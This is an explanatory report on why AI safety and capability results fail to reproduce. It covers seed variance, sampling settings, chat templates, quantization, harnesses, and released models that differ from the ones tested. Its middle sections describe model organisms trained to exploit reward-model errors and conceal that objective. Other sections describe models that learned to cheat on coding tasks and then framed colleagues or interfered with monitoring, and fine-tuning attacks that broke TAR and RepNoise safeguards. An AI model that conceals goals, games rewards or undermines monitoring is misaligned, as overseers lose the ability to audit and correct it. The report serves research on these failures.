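The experimenters would have counted two susceptible models if they had used only seed 100, and five if they had used only seed 200. But every gap in the table points the same way, and some fell short of the threshold for significance, so the lower three rows don't show that the effect was present in one run and absent in the other. A reader who sees "replicated on one seed out of two" needs to compare the sizes of the gaps to judge whether the runs disagree.

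Seed 200 also gave the larger gap in all five models. By chance, one seed or the other would do so about one time in sixteen. The seed might have fixed something the models shared, such as the order of the examples, in which case the five comparisons are not fully independent.

The seed can change when misalignment appears as well as how severe it is. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A team that released the step 20 checkpoint would have published a significantly misaligned model with the second seed but not with the first.

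Some apparent differences between runs come from testing too few answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), models trained with different learning schedules had similar levels of misalignment, and the largest difference in score shrank as the evaluation sample grew. Those experiments changed the schedule, so they don't directly measure variation between seeds, but they suggest collecting more answers from two models before concluding that their training runs diverged.

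Scoring more answers from one training run doesn't show how much separate runs differ. Domingues and colleagues tested 104 combinations of model and training data, and say that trying several seeds for each would have required far more computing. They acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates cover variation in the evaluation data but not the full variation between fine-tuning runs. A rerun's score could therefore fall well outside such error bars even if nobody made a mistake.

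### Public stand-ins for private models

Safety researchers often train a model to have a bad trait so that they can study the trait, and call the result a model organism. When the base model is private, outsiders can't get the original model organism and have to build a similar one.

Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model Haiku to have a hidden objective, for an auditing game in which four teams investigated the model. The model learned to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to one of the errors described in the invented documents it trained on, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

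Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used the same documents, which describe 52 such errors, and trained the model in the original's three stages: first on the documents, then to exploit the errors, and finally to keep quiet about exploiting them.

In the second stage, however, the original team had used example answers followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. Sheshadri and colleagues considered the software for this too complex and instead used direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. They also tried training on good examples alone, but the resulting model was worse at exploiting errors left out of this stage.

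The public model reproduces the main behaviors. It exploits both the errors it practiced on and errors held back from that practice, which is evidence that it learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. After the final stage, it almost never admits to its objective when an automated interrogator questions it.

Other results did not carry over to the Llama version. The original team had found two ways around the concealment. Asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation revealed relevant information in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. With Llama, both rates were close to zero. Another test put a news article describing a new preference in the prompt. Training had made Haiku more inclined to act on the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model, by 11 percentage points compared with other sources.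 Llama showed only a small increase, with largely overlapping error bars.

Researchers who test auditing methods on the public model should therefore not assume that methods that fail on it would also fail on Anthropic's Haiku model. Having the model continue a text about the assistant, for example, looks useless on the public model but modestly effective on Haiku. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not repeat the auditing game, so we don't know whether human teams would uncover the Llama model's objective. The public model is evidence that this kind of training can produce a concealed objective, but results from it can't confirm any particular number measured on Haiku.

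In another Anthropic experiment, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute also lacked Claude's weights and the details of its training, so they reproduced the experiment with two families of open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Many of the open models learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent.

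Some of their models learned about the cheats from invented documents, and others from both the documents and the prompt. The researchers trained with two seeds and published results for both seeds for three set-ups. The overall rate in the table below averages six tests, including Frame Colleague, which gives the model a chance to frame a colleague.

| Model and source of information | Overall, seed 1 | Overall, seed 2 | Frame Colleague, seed 1 | Frame Colleague, seed 2 |
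|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8% | 10.0% | 65% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 6.3% | 5.7% | 25% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 10.1% | 14.8% | 44% | 71% |

Much of the variation between seeds doesn't show in the overall rates. In the first row, Frame Colleague falls by 26 points from one seed to the other, while the average of all six tests falls by less than 3. Random variation in the answers would rarely produce a gap that wide, even if each Frame Colleague rate came from only 100 answers. With Olmo 32B, the averages nearly match because the second seed framed colleagues less but interfered with monitoring more (15% versus 9%). The seed would matter a lot to someone who downloaded one of these models to study a particular behavior.

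### How large a difference should a rerun produce?

Suppose independent runs of a recipe give misalignment rates with a standard deviation of s. The difference between two runs then has a variance of s² + s² = 2s², so its standard deviation is √2 × s. This is larger than s because the paper's rate also comes from a single run, though readers tend to treat it as the true value.

If a recipe has an average rate of 6% and a standard deviation between runs, s, of 2 percentage points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 times that, or about 5.5 points either way. So if a paper reported 8% and an honest rerun got 3%, the gap would not be cause for suspicion.

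The value of 2 points is a reasonable assumption. Pooling the three pairs of overall rates from Golechha and colleagues gives an s of about 2.2 points, although those rates come from different models with a different kind of training. A single pair of runs would be almost useless for estimating s, because the 95% confidence interval would extend from less than half the estimate to about thirty times it. With five runs, the interval narrows to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate.

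Testing adds more variation. If each model gives 800 answers and 6% are misaligned, random variation in the answers adds a standard deviation of up to 0.84 points per model. This widens the expected range for the difference between the models from 5.5 points to about 6. With only 100 answers per model, that standard deviation rises to as much as 2.4 points, which is more than the training runs contribute in this example.

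A new run's score tends to be closer to a published average of several runs than to the score of a single published run. The difference between one new run and an average of k earlier runs has a standard deviation of s × √(1 + 1/k). With five earlier runs, the range in the example is 4.3 points either way. Averaging more runs can't bring it below 3.9 points, because the new run still varies. If the released model is one of the five runs in the average, its score should lie within about 3.5 points of the published mean.

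If the true average for the Qwen-Coder models is 6% and s is 2 points, a run with a rate of zero lies three standard deviations below the average, which would happen about once in 700 runs. A true rate of zero from EleutherAI would then suggest some difference in the recipe. But if the average is nearer the 2% that Cundy observed, a run with almost no misalignment would not be unusual. The one-in-700 figure also assumes a bell curve, which is a poor approximation this close to zero because rates can't be negative. Several more runs of the original recipe, each with a large sample of answers, would settle the question better than further calculation.

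### Releasing the best of several runs

Authors may choose which run to release by its score, although the comparison so far assumes they don't. A team releasing a model organism wants one that clearly shows the bad trait, and a team releasing a safer model prefers its safest run. Either choice makes the released model unrepresentative of its recipe.

If the rates of independent runs follow a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the example, where the recipe's average rate is 6%, the most misaligned of five runs would have a rate of about 8.3% and the least misaligned about 3.7%. With ten runs, the highest would be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 9.1%.

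If the selected run is the best of five, a new run of the same recipe will probably have a lower rate. Each of the six runs is equally likely to have the highest rate, so the new one has only a one in six chance of beating the other five. This holds whether or not the rates follow a bell curve. Outsiders who train once and get a weaker effect may blame their own code when they just got an ordinary run.

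Choosing the run with the highest measured score also favors runs that were lucky in testing. With 800 answers per model, the highest of five measured rates would average about 8.5%. Testing the same weights again would give about 8.1% on average, because part of the excess was due to which answers were sampled. Retraining would bring the average back to 6%. Selection should therefore produce a modest drop when the original weights are retested and a larger one when the model is retrained, even if everyone involved did careful work.

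Authors can also select checkpoints within a run. For most of their results, Golechha and colleagues picked the checkpoint just after cheating peaked, and they say so. Because they chose by the rate of cheating and not by the misalignment scores, the choice should inflate those scores less than picking the most misaligned checkpoint would.

Publishing the strongest run is fine if the authors identify it and report the results of every run they trained. Readers can then use the selected run's score to check the model they downloaded and the average across runs to judge the recipe.

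## How can identical weights give different results?

Someone who downloads the exact checkpoint that a paper evaluated avoids the variation between training runs. To run it, they still have to choose how to pick each token, what text to put around the question, what numerical precision to use, and what other software to connect to it. Some of these choices change a score by a point or two, and others by more than thirty.

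### Temperature and other sampling settings

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The program turns the logits into probabilities, and the temperature T controls how strongly those probabilities favor the leading token. For a token i with logit z_i, the probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Moving T away from 1 has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that they add up to 100% again. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots.

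Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the model's answer can start with only three tokens. At temperature 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 80%, "Sure" 15% and "Well" 5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and divides each square by their total. The squares are 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.665, so the probability of "Sure" falls to 0.0225 / 0.665, or 3.4%.

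| First token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 100% | 96.2% | 80% | 59.4% |
| "Sure" | 0% | 3.4% | 15% | 25.7% |
| "Well" | 0% | 0.4% | 5% | 14.9% |

The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, so programs treat 0 as an instruction to always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

If an answer that starts with "Sure" always goes on to help, and the other two never do, these weights produce a harmful answer 15% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Repeated attempts widen the gap. A user who asks ten times at temperature 1 has a 1 − 0.85¹⁰ chance, or about 80%, of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with about 29% at temperature 0.5 and zero at temperature 0.

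Greedy decoding can also make a model look worse. If "Sure" were the most likely first token, at 60%, greedy decoding would raise the compliance rate from 60% to 100%. For each question, the rate becomes either 0% or 100%. In the invented Heron-Med example, the paper reported 20% misaligned answers to eight questions at temperature 1. At temperature 0, with one coherent answer to each question, the rate can be 12.5% or 25% but not 20%, so a reader who used greedy decoding would fail to match the paper even with identical files.

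Another common setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. The program takes tokens, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches p, and drops the rest. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "Sorry" and "Sure", and the chance of "Sure" rises slightly to 15.8%. A top-p of 0.75 keeps only "Sorry", so the model refuses every time. Low temperatures and low top-p values both suppress unlikely tokens, so they matter most for rare behavior, which safety papers often measure.

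Many users never choose these settings. Hugging Face's Transformers library reads defaults from generation_config.json, a file in the model's repository that can set the temperature, top-p and maximum answer length. If the owner changes the temperature in that file, a script that doesn't set its own will sample answers differently, even though the weight files and their checksums stay the same.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much such choices affect results in mathematics. They first listed the settings developers had used to test 21 open reasoning models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of answers per problem from 1 to 64.

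Hochlehnert and colleagues then ran nine models themselves. Changing only the temperature, between 0 and 1, moved a model's average accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and changing only top-p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to raise scores and make them vary more from run to run. Shorter length limits lowered scores, partly because they cut off some answers. Chance also had a large effect, since one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on a test this small.

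Several published improvements disappeared when the models were retested on the same software and hardware, with ten runs each and sampling settings tuned for each model. For example, the developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests after further training a small DeepSeek model.

| Model | AIME'24 score on re-testing | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
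| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (the starting model) | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 |

The public Open-RS files may well be the same models its developers tested. The gain they reported probably came from comparing scores measured under different conditions, or from too few runs. DeepScaleR started from the same DeepSeek model and still showed a clear improvement under standard conditions.

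Temperature may affect safety scores differently from scores on competition problems, where a solution can run to thousands of tokens and any of them can go wrong. A refusal often depends on the first few tokens.

### Chat templates and system prompts

Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested three prompt formats: a mathematical instruction inside the model's chat template, the template alone, and the bare question. Models trained to follow instructions did best with both the mathematical instruction and the template, and worst with the bare question.

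A missing template usually makes a model look less capable. If the model is supposed to lack some ability, this error makes its safeguard look more effective than it is. This happened with TAR-Bio-v1, the first public version of the TAR biosecurity model.

The standard version of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, presents a question with four options and no chat template. It then checks which of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token, without having the model write an answer. TAR-Bio-v1 scored about 25% in this format.

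Qi and colleagues wrapped the same questions in Llama 3's chat template. The model then mostly replied in sentences that didn't necessarily start with an answer letter, so checking only the first token could have missed its choice. They let it finish each reply, then had GPT-4o and human readers identify the option it had chosen. The score was consistently above 45% with both GPT-4o and human readers.

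This comparison changed both the template and how answers were read, so it can't show how much each contributed. Still, a model without the knowledge could not score 45% in any format, while a score of 25% shows only that one format failed to bring the knowledge out. A claim that a model has lost some knowledge therefore needs evidence from several formats, and it is false if the knowledge reappears in any format. Qi and colleagues accept that nobody can try every template and suggest testing a few reasonable ones.

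Templates can also add text that the user never wrote. The template for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the open model from the insecure-code experiments, inserts a default system prompt when the user gives none. This prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. A researcher who reports using "no system prompt" may therefore have used this one. Someone who builds the prompt by hand or supplies an empty system prompt runs the same weights without that text.

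It's hard to predict whether the model would give more misaligned answers with the template's added text or without it. If the fine-tuning examples passed through the same template, the model learned its bad behavior with that text in front of every example, and might show it more readily when the text is present. But the text also includes an instruction to be a helpful assistant, which might have the opposite effect. A paper can remove the ambiguity by printing one complete prompt exactly as the model receives it.

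Evaluation programs differ in how they format prompts and find the answer in a reply. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two programs, lighteval and evalchemy, with the same hardware, seeds and sampling settings. One model scored 26.6% on AIME'24 in both. The other, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. Over three runs of 30 problems, that gap is four answers out of 90, so it could easily be chance.

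### Chance in a test that includes training

Some safety tests fine-tune the model before scoring it, so the result depends on chance in both the fine-tuning and the answers. RepNoise, like TAR, is a safeguard meant to survive an attacker's fine-tuning. It trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful material moves toward random noise. Its developers applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, and reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

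To check such a claim, testers have to carry out the attack, and the result can depend on the order of the attacker's examples, as it did with TAR. The RepNoise code never shuffled the examples and used greedy decoding for the answers, so it gave the same result each time.

Qi and colleagues used the developers' own checkpoint, code, data, attack settings and harmfulness classifier. They changed only one thing, shuffling the examples, and ran each attack with five seeds. The original code reproduced the published results without shuffling, and those results fell within the range of the five shuffled runs. But at two of the learning rates they tried, the most harmful run scored almost as high for harmfulness as the Llama model without the safeguard.

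The published numbers were accurate and repeatable, but they were a poor measure of the risk. An attacker can run the attack several times and keep the most harmful model, so the worst of the five runs matters more than the average.

The program that runs the attack can also affect the results. When Qi and colleagues switched to Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning program, with the same weights and attack settings, the attacks succeeded more consistently and RepNoise did no better than the unprotected model. The two programs differed in small ways, including which parts of each example counted toward the training loss.

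Qi and colleagues found something similar with TAR-Bio-v2, the retrained TAR model. In attacks that failed, the first few updates were huge, and they suspect that these updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. They designed an attack that raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps, instead of the 30 in one of the original attacks, and then slowly lowered it. The new attack succeeded much more reliably. Part of TAR's apparent resistance therefore came from how the original attacks started, which an attacker can change.

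### Rounding and batch size

Greedy decoding may give different text from one run to the next, even though it involves no random draws. This is because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, as it does in training.

The order can change with the batch size, the number of prompts the processor handles at once, because the software may split its sums differently for 8 prompts than for 32. *Beyond Reproducibility*, which studies the resulting changes in token probabilities, identifies batch size as their source when a model runs on a single graphics processor. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with showing that this is a main reason why hosted models give different answers to the same prompt. On a busy server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending prompts at that moment.

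A tiny change in a logit matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives an example from one model answering the same question in two set-ups. In the first, "know" was the most likely next token at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the second, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose a different word in each set-up, and because each token depends on all the earlier ones, the rest of the answers could differ completely.

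Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. They repeated this in three number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. BF16 and FP16 both use 16, but FP16 uses more of them for precision. The table gives the standard deviation of the AIME'24 score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

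| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models vary most because they write long chains of reasoning, which contain many near-ties between possible next tokens and give a small difference more time to grow. In BF16, the length of the first model's answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. FP32 removed the variation on this test, while FP16 reduced it for only three of the four models.

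The 9.15 points also reflect the test's small size, since they amount to fewer than three of its 30 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Rounding isn't biased toward right or wrong answers, so its effects tend to cancel out over a large test. The same should apply to a refusal rate over many questions, although individual answers may still change. Failing to reproduce one answer printed in a paper, even at temperature 0, is therefore very little evidence that the weights are different.

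Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran models on five computing clusters with different hardware. One Open-RS model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points between clusters, even after they averaged several runs on each. Hardware probably caused only part of this variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, as Open-RS1's did in the re-test, and each cluster's score is the average of ten runs, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five scores.

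The simplest way to reduce or remove the variation from rounding is to calculate in FP32, but storing the weights in that format takes twice as much memory as a 16-bit format. Yuan and colleagues instead keep the weights in 16 bits and do the calculations in 32. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes low-level code that gives identical output whatever the batch size. Identical output makes it easier to confirm that two people have the same weights and settings, but it doesn't show whether their result is typical, as the RepNoise code demonstrated.

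### Quantized copies

Unlike rounding during calculation, quantization changes the stored weights, and it usually rounds much more coarsely. Heron-Med's 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 4 bits each they take up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, so many people who download a model run a quantized copy.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Quantization programs usually divide the weights into small blocks and choose a scale for each. Suppose the available values in one block run from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01. BF16 values near 0.03 are about 0.00012 apart, so the 4-bit steps are roughly eighty times larger.

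Steps this large can interfere with fine-tuning, which often changes each weight only slightly. If safety training moves a weight from 0.032 to 0.034, both values round to 0.03 and the change disappears. If it moves another weight from 0.034 to 0.036, the rounded value jumps from 0.03 to 0.04, five times the original change. Over many weights, the lost and exaggerated changes roughly balance, so the quantized copy keeps the general direction of the training but adds a lot of noise. We can't predict from the arithmetic alone whether a particular refusal or bad habit will survive.

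The experiments described earlier don't isolate the effect of quantization. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation* used 4-bit copies and could only suggest that quantization explained some of their failures. Xplorer1 and Cundy used 4-bit base models during fine-tuning, which affects what a model learns as well as how precisely its weights are stored. A cleaner test would quantize one finished model and give both versions the same questions, with the same template, sampling settings and judge. Until somebody does that for a given model, a published refusal or misalignment rate for the full-precision weights is only a rough guide to how a quantized copy will behave.

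### Software around the model

The harness, the scaffolding that takes a model through a long task, controls what the model can see and do at each step. It can matter more than any other setting discussed so far, as results on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test show. The test is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

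In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from only a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also began deleting the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

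OpenAI wrote a version that, like its products, kept the model's reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later ran the same kind of comparison and found a larger gap.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the next model in two set-ups. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before acting.

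| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort shifts scores by up to 45 points with the standard harness but only about 3 with the adapted one, partly because the adapted harness's scores are already close to 100%. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so adding a fixed number of points can't convert one harness's scores into the other's. A score is therefore meaningful only when reported with both the harness and the effort level.

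GPT-6.2 Astra showed the same pattern in November. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it got this score with the adapted harness and scored 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap, scoring 97.5% with the adapted harness and 49.8% with the standard one.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, which makes comparisons between models fairer. The adapted harness gives a score closer to what a model can do in the products people use. That score is usually more important when testing for dangerous abilities, because a harness that keeps deleting the model's work could make a capable model look harmless.

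Readers can easily confuse scores from the two harnesses. In a single column for ARC-AGI-3, the Results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6, released two months later, at 99.95%, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but about 37 points of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

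## When do developers test one version and release another?

Before a release, a developer usually has several versions of a model, which may differ in their final training, how much they reason before answering, or how long they have trained. A published score sometimes comes from a version that the public doesn't get. Changing the temperature or harness then won't reproduce the score, because the weights that produced it aren't available.

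This kind of mismatch can make a released model look better or worse than it is. Pre-release versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3 scored higher than the public ones. But the most alarming safety findings about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came from an early version that Anthropic later changed.

### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena ranks chat models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site, formerly Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, fits a score to each model from these votes. If one model scores d points more than another, the estimated chance that a voter prefers it is

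1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of two models, Scout and the larger Maverick. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an LMArena score of 1417, which ranked second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. The score made Maverick look like the best-liked chat model that anyone could download.

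But the announcement attributes the score to "an experimental chat version", which LMArena listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The phrase comes in the middle of a sentence about how much performance Maverick offers for its cost, so readers could easily assume the released model earned the score. The independent researcher Simon Willison made this mistake in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) and later added a correction. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's materials also described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

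Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model tuned to human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers, and added the public weights to the site. The Decoder (2025) reported that those weights ranked 32nd by April 12.

The experimental version's published answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. With LMArena's style control, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, it fell from second place to fifth. That is still far above the released version's 32nd place, so length and formatting probably don't explain the whole gap, although style control may not remove the effect of a chattier tone.

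A rank of 32nd doesn't make the released Maverick a bad model. The Decoder points out that neighboring scores were often very close, and that some older Qwen models ranked above widely used Claude models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th on an index that combines many benchmarks, out of the 101 models the institute was tracking at the time.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a rumor that the company had trained its models on test questions, and blamed reports of uneven quality on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. That may well explain some of the complaints, since a bad set-up can make a good model perform badly. But hosting problems can't explain the fall from second to 32nd, because those ranks belong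 to two different models.

A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg gave a plainer account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in remarks that Willison reprints. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning. He was criticizing the benchmark, but his remark also confirms that the score of 1417 reflected extra training that the downloadable Maverick did not have.

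The score could still support the claim that Maverick can be tuned to please LMArena's voters, but the announcement doesn't explain how to do it, and most readers wanted to know about the released model. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me", because he couldn't use the model that received it.

### Choosing among private versions

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions tested on LMArena, which lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these models by collecting about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and working out which company each anonymous model belonged to. They attributed 27 to Meta, all from March, and 10 to Google. Including LMArena's separate leaderboard for images brings Meta's total to 43. They could not see how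 these versions scored, so their count doesn't show how Meta chose the one it advertised.

Testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because part of the top score is luck. The same thing happens when a developer releases the best of several training runs. To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI company Cohere, submitted one of Cohere's models twice under different labels. The identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

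Arena replied that the gap is only noise because the two scores' error ranges overlap. That is correct, but a company that can discard its lower scores benefits from noise. The 95% ranges were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points per score. On average, the better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

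Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. The two figures are compatible, since more votes make each score less noisy. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that gave much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. The smaller numbers are more believable as estimates of the gain from luck alone.

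Versions can score differently because of real differences between them as well as luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists in the company's internal tests, which scored 1059 and 1097. A company that released the second version would probably give its users a model they like more. Arena defends private testing on these grounds. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it calls the practice "a positive thing" if it helps models suit people's preferences.

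This defense is good as long as the company releases the version it picked, because users then get the benefit and new votes on the public model gradually correct for the luck. With Maverick, users got a different model, and extra votes on the experimental version could never have produced a score for the public weights.

### LMArena's rules

The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, which seems generous. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had said that the leaderboard would list only models that third parties could use through open weights, a programming interface (API) or an online service. The experimental Maverick appears not to have been available in any of these ways. But the rule covered only access and did not require a model on the leaderboard to be the same as a public model with nearly the same name.

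After the Maverick controversy, LMArena promised to update its policy. The May 27, 2025 version (LMArena, 2025) mainly addressed scores that were high by luck. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, its score would be provisional until the public model had collected 2,000 new votes. The policy still did not require the released model to match the tested one.

A later edition of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the model. The company must also keep the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days.

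This would have covered a case much like Maverick's, but it relies heavily on the company to tell the truth. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference, which would be hard for a model with private weights unless its answers changed noticeably. The April edition also lets the company choose a system prompt for the test, so even identical weights could run with instructions the public doesn't have. An undated edition, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same identity clause but doesn't mention system prompts.

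Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena adopted neither proposal. Companies can still test several versions anonymously, subject to Arena's capacity, and receive the results privately.

### The o3 of December and the o3 of April

Meta advertised one version on the day it released another, but o3's scores came out about four months before its release. OpenAI presented the model in December 2024, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that it had scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within a fixed computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI also said that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, most rival models solved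 about 2% at the time.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower on both tests.

| | December 2024 preview | April 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, low computing | 75.7% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing | 87.5% (high) | 53% (medium) |
| FrontierMath | Over 25%, measured by OpenAI | About 10%, measured by Epoch AI |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Direct training on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Yes | No |

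OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model had not trained on it directly. ARC Prize publishes a training set for this purpose and scores models on other puzzles, so this wasn't cheating, but training on similar puzzles may still have raised the preview's score. The preview also had different weights and a larger computing budget. The released model's lower score therefore has three possible causes, and no published test separates their effects.

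The FrontierMath comparison is even less exact, because the questions changed as well. The November 2024 edition had 180 problems and the February 2025 edition had 290, according to a passage by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, reprinted by BusinessGhana. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, noted that OpenAI's Mark Chen had tied the company's December score of 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". An ordinary customer in April therefore had a different model from the one behind that score, and it ran with less computing power.

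Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimized the released version for real-world use and speed, so its benchmark results might differ. That is a sensible way to make a product, since few people would pay or wait for an answer that takes 172 times as much computing. But OpenAI used the name "o3" for both versions, so the December scores seemed to describe the product released in April.

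ARC Prize handled the confusion well. On the day of the release, it put a notice at the top of its December article saying the tested version was not the one on sale. It also began calling the earlier model o3-preview, which lets people quote the old score without attributing it to the wrong model.

### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

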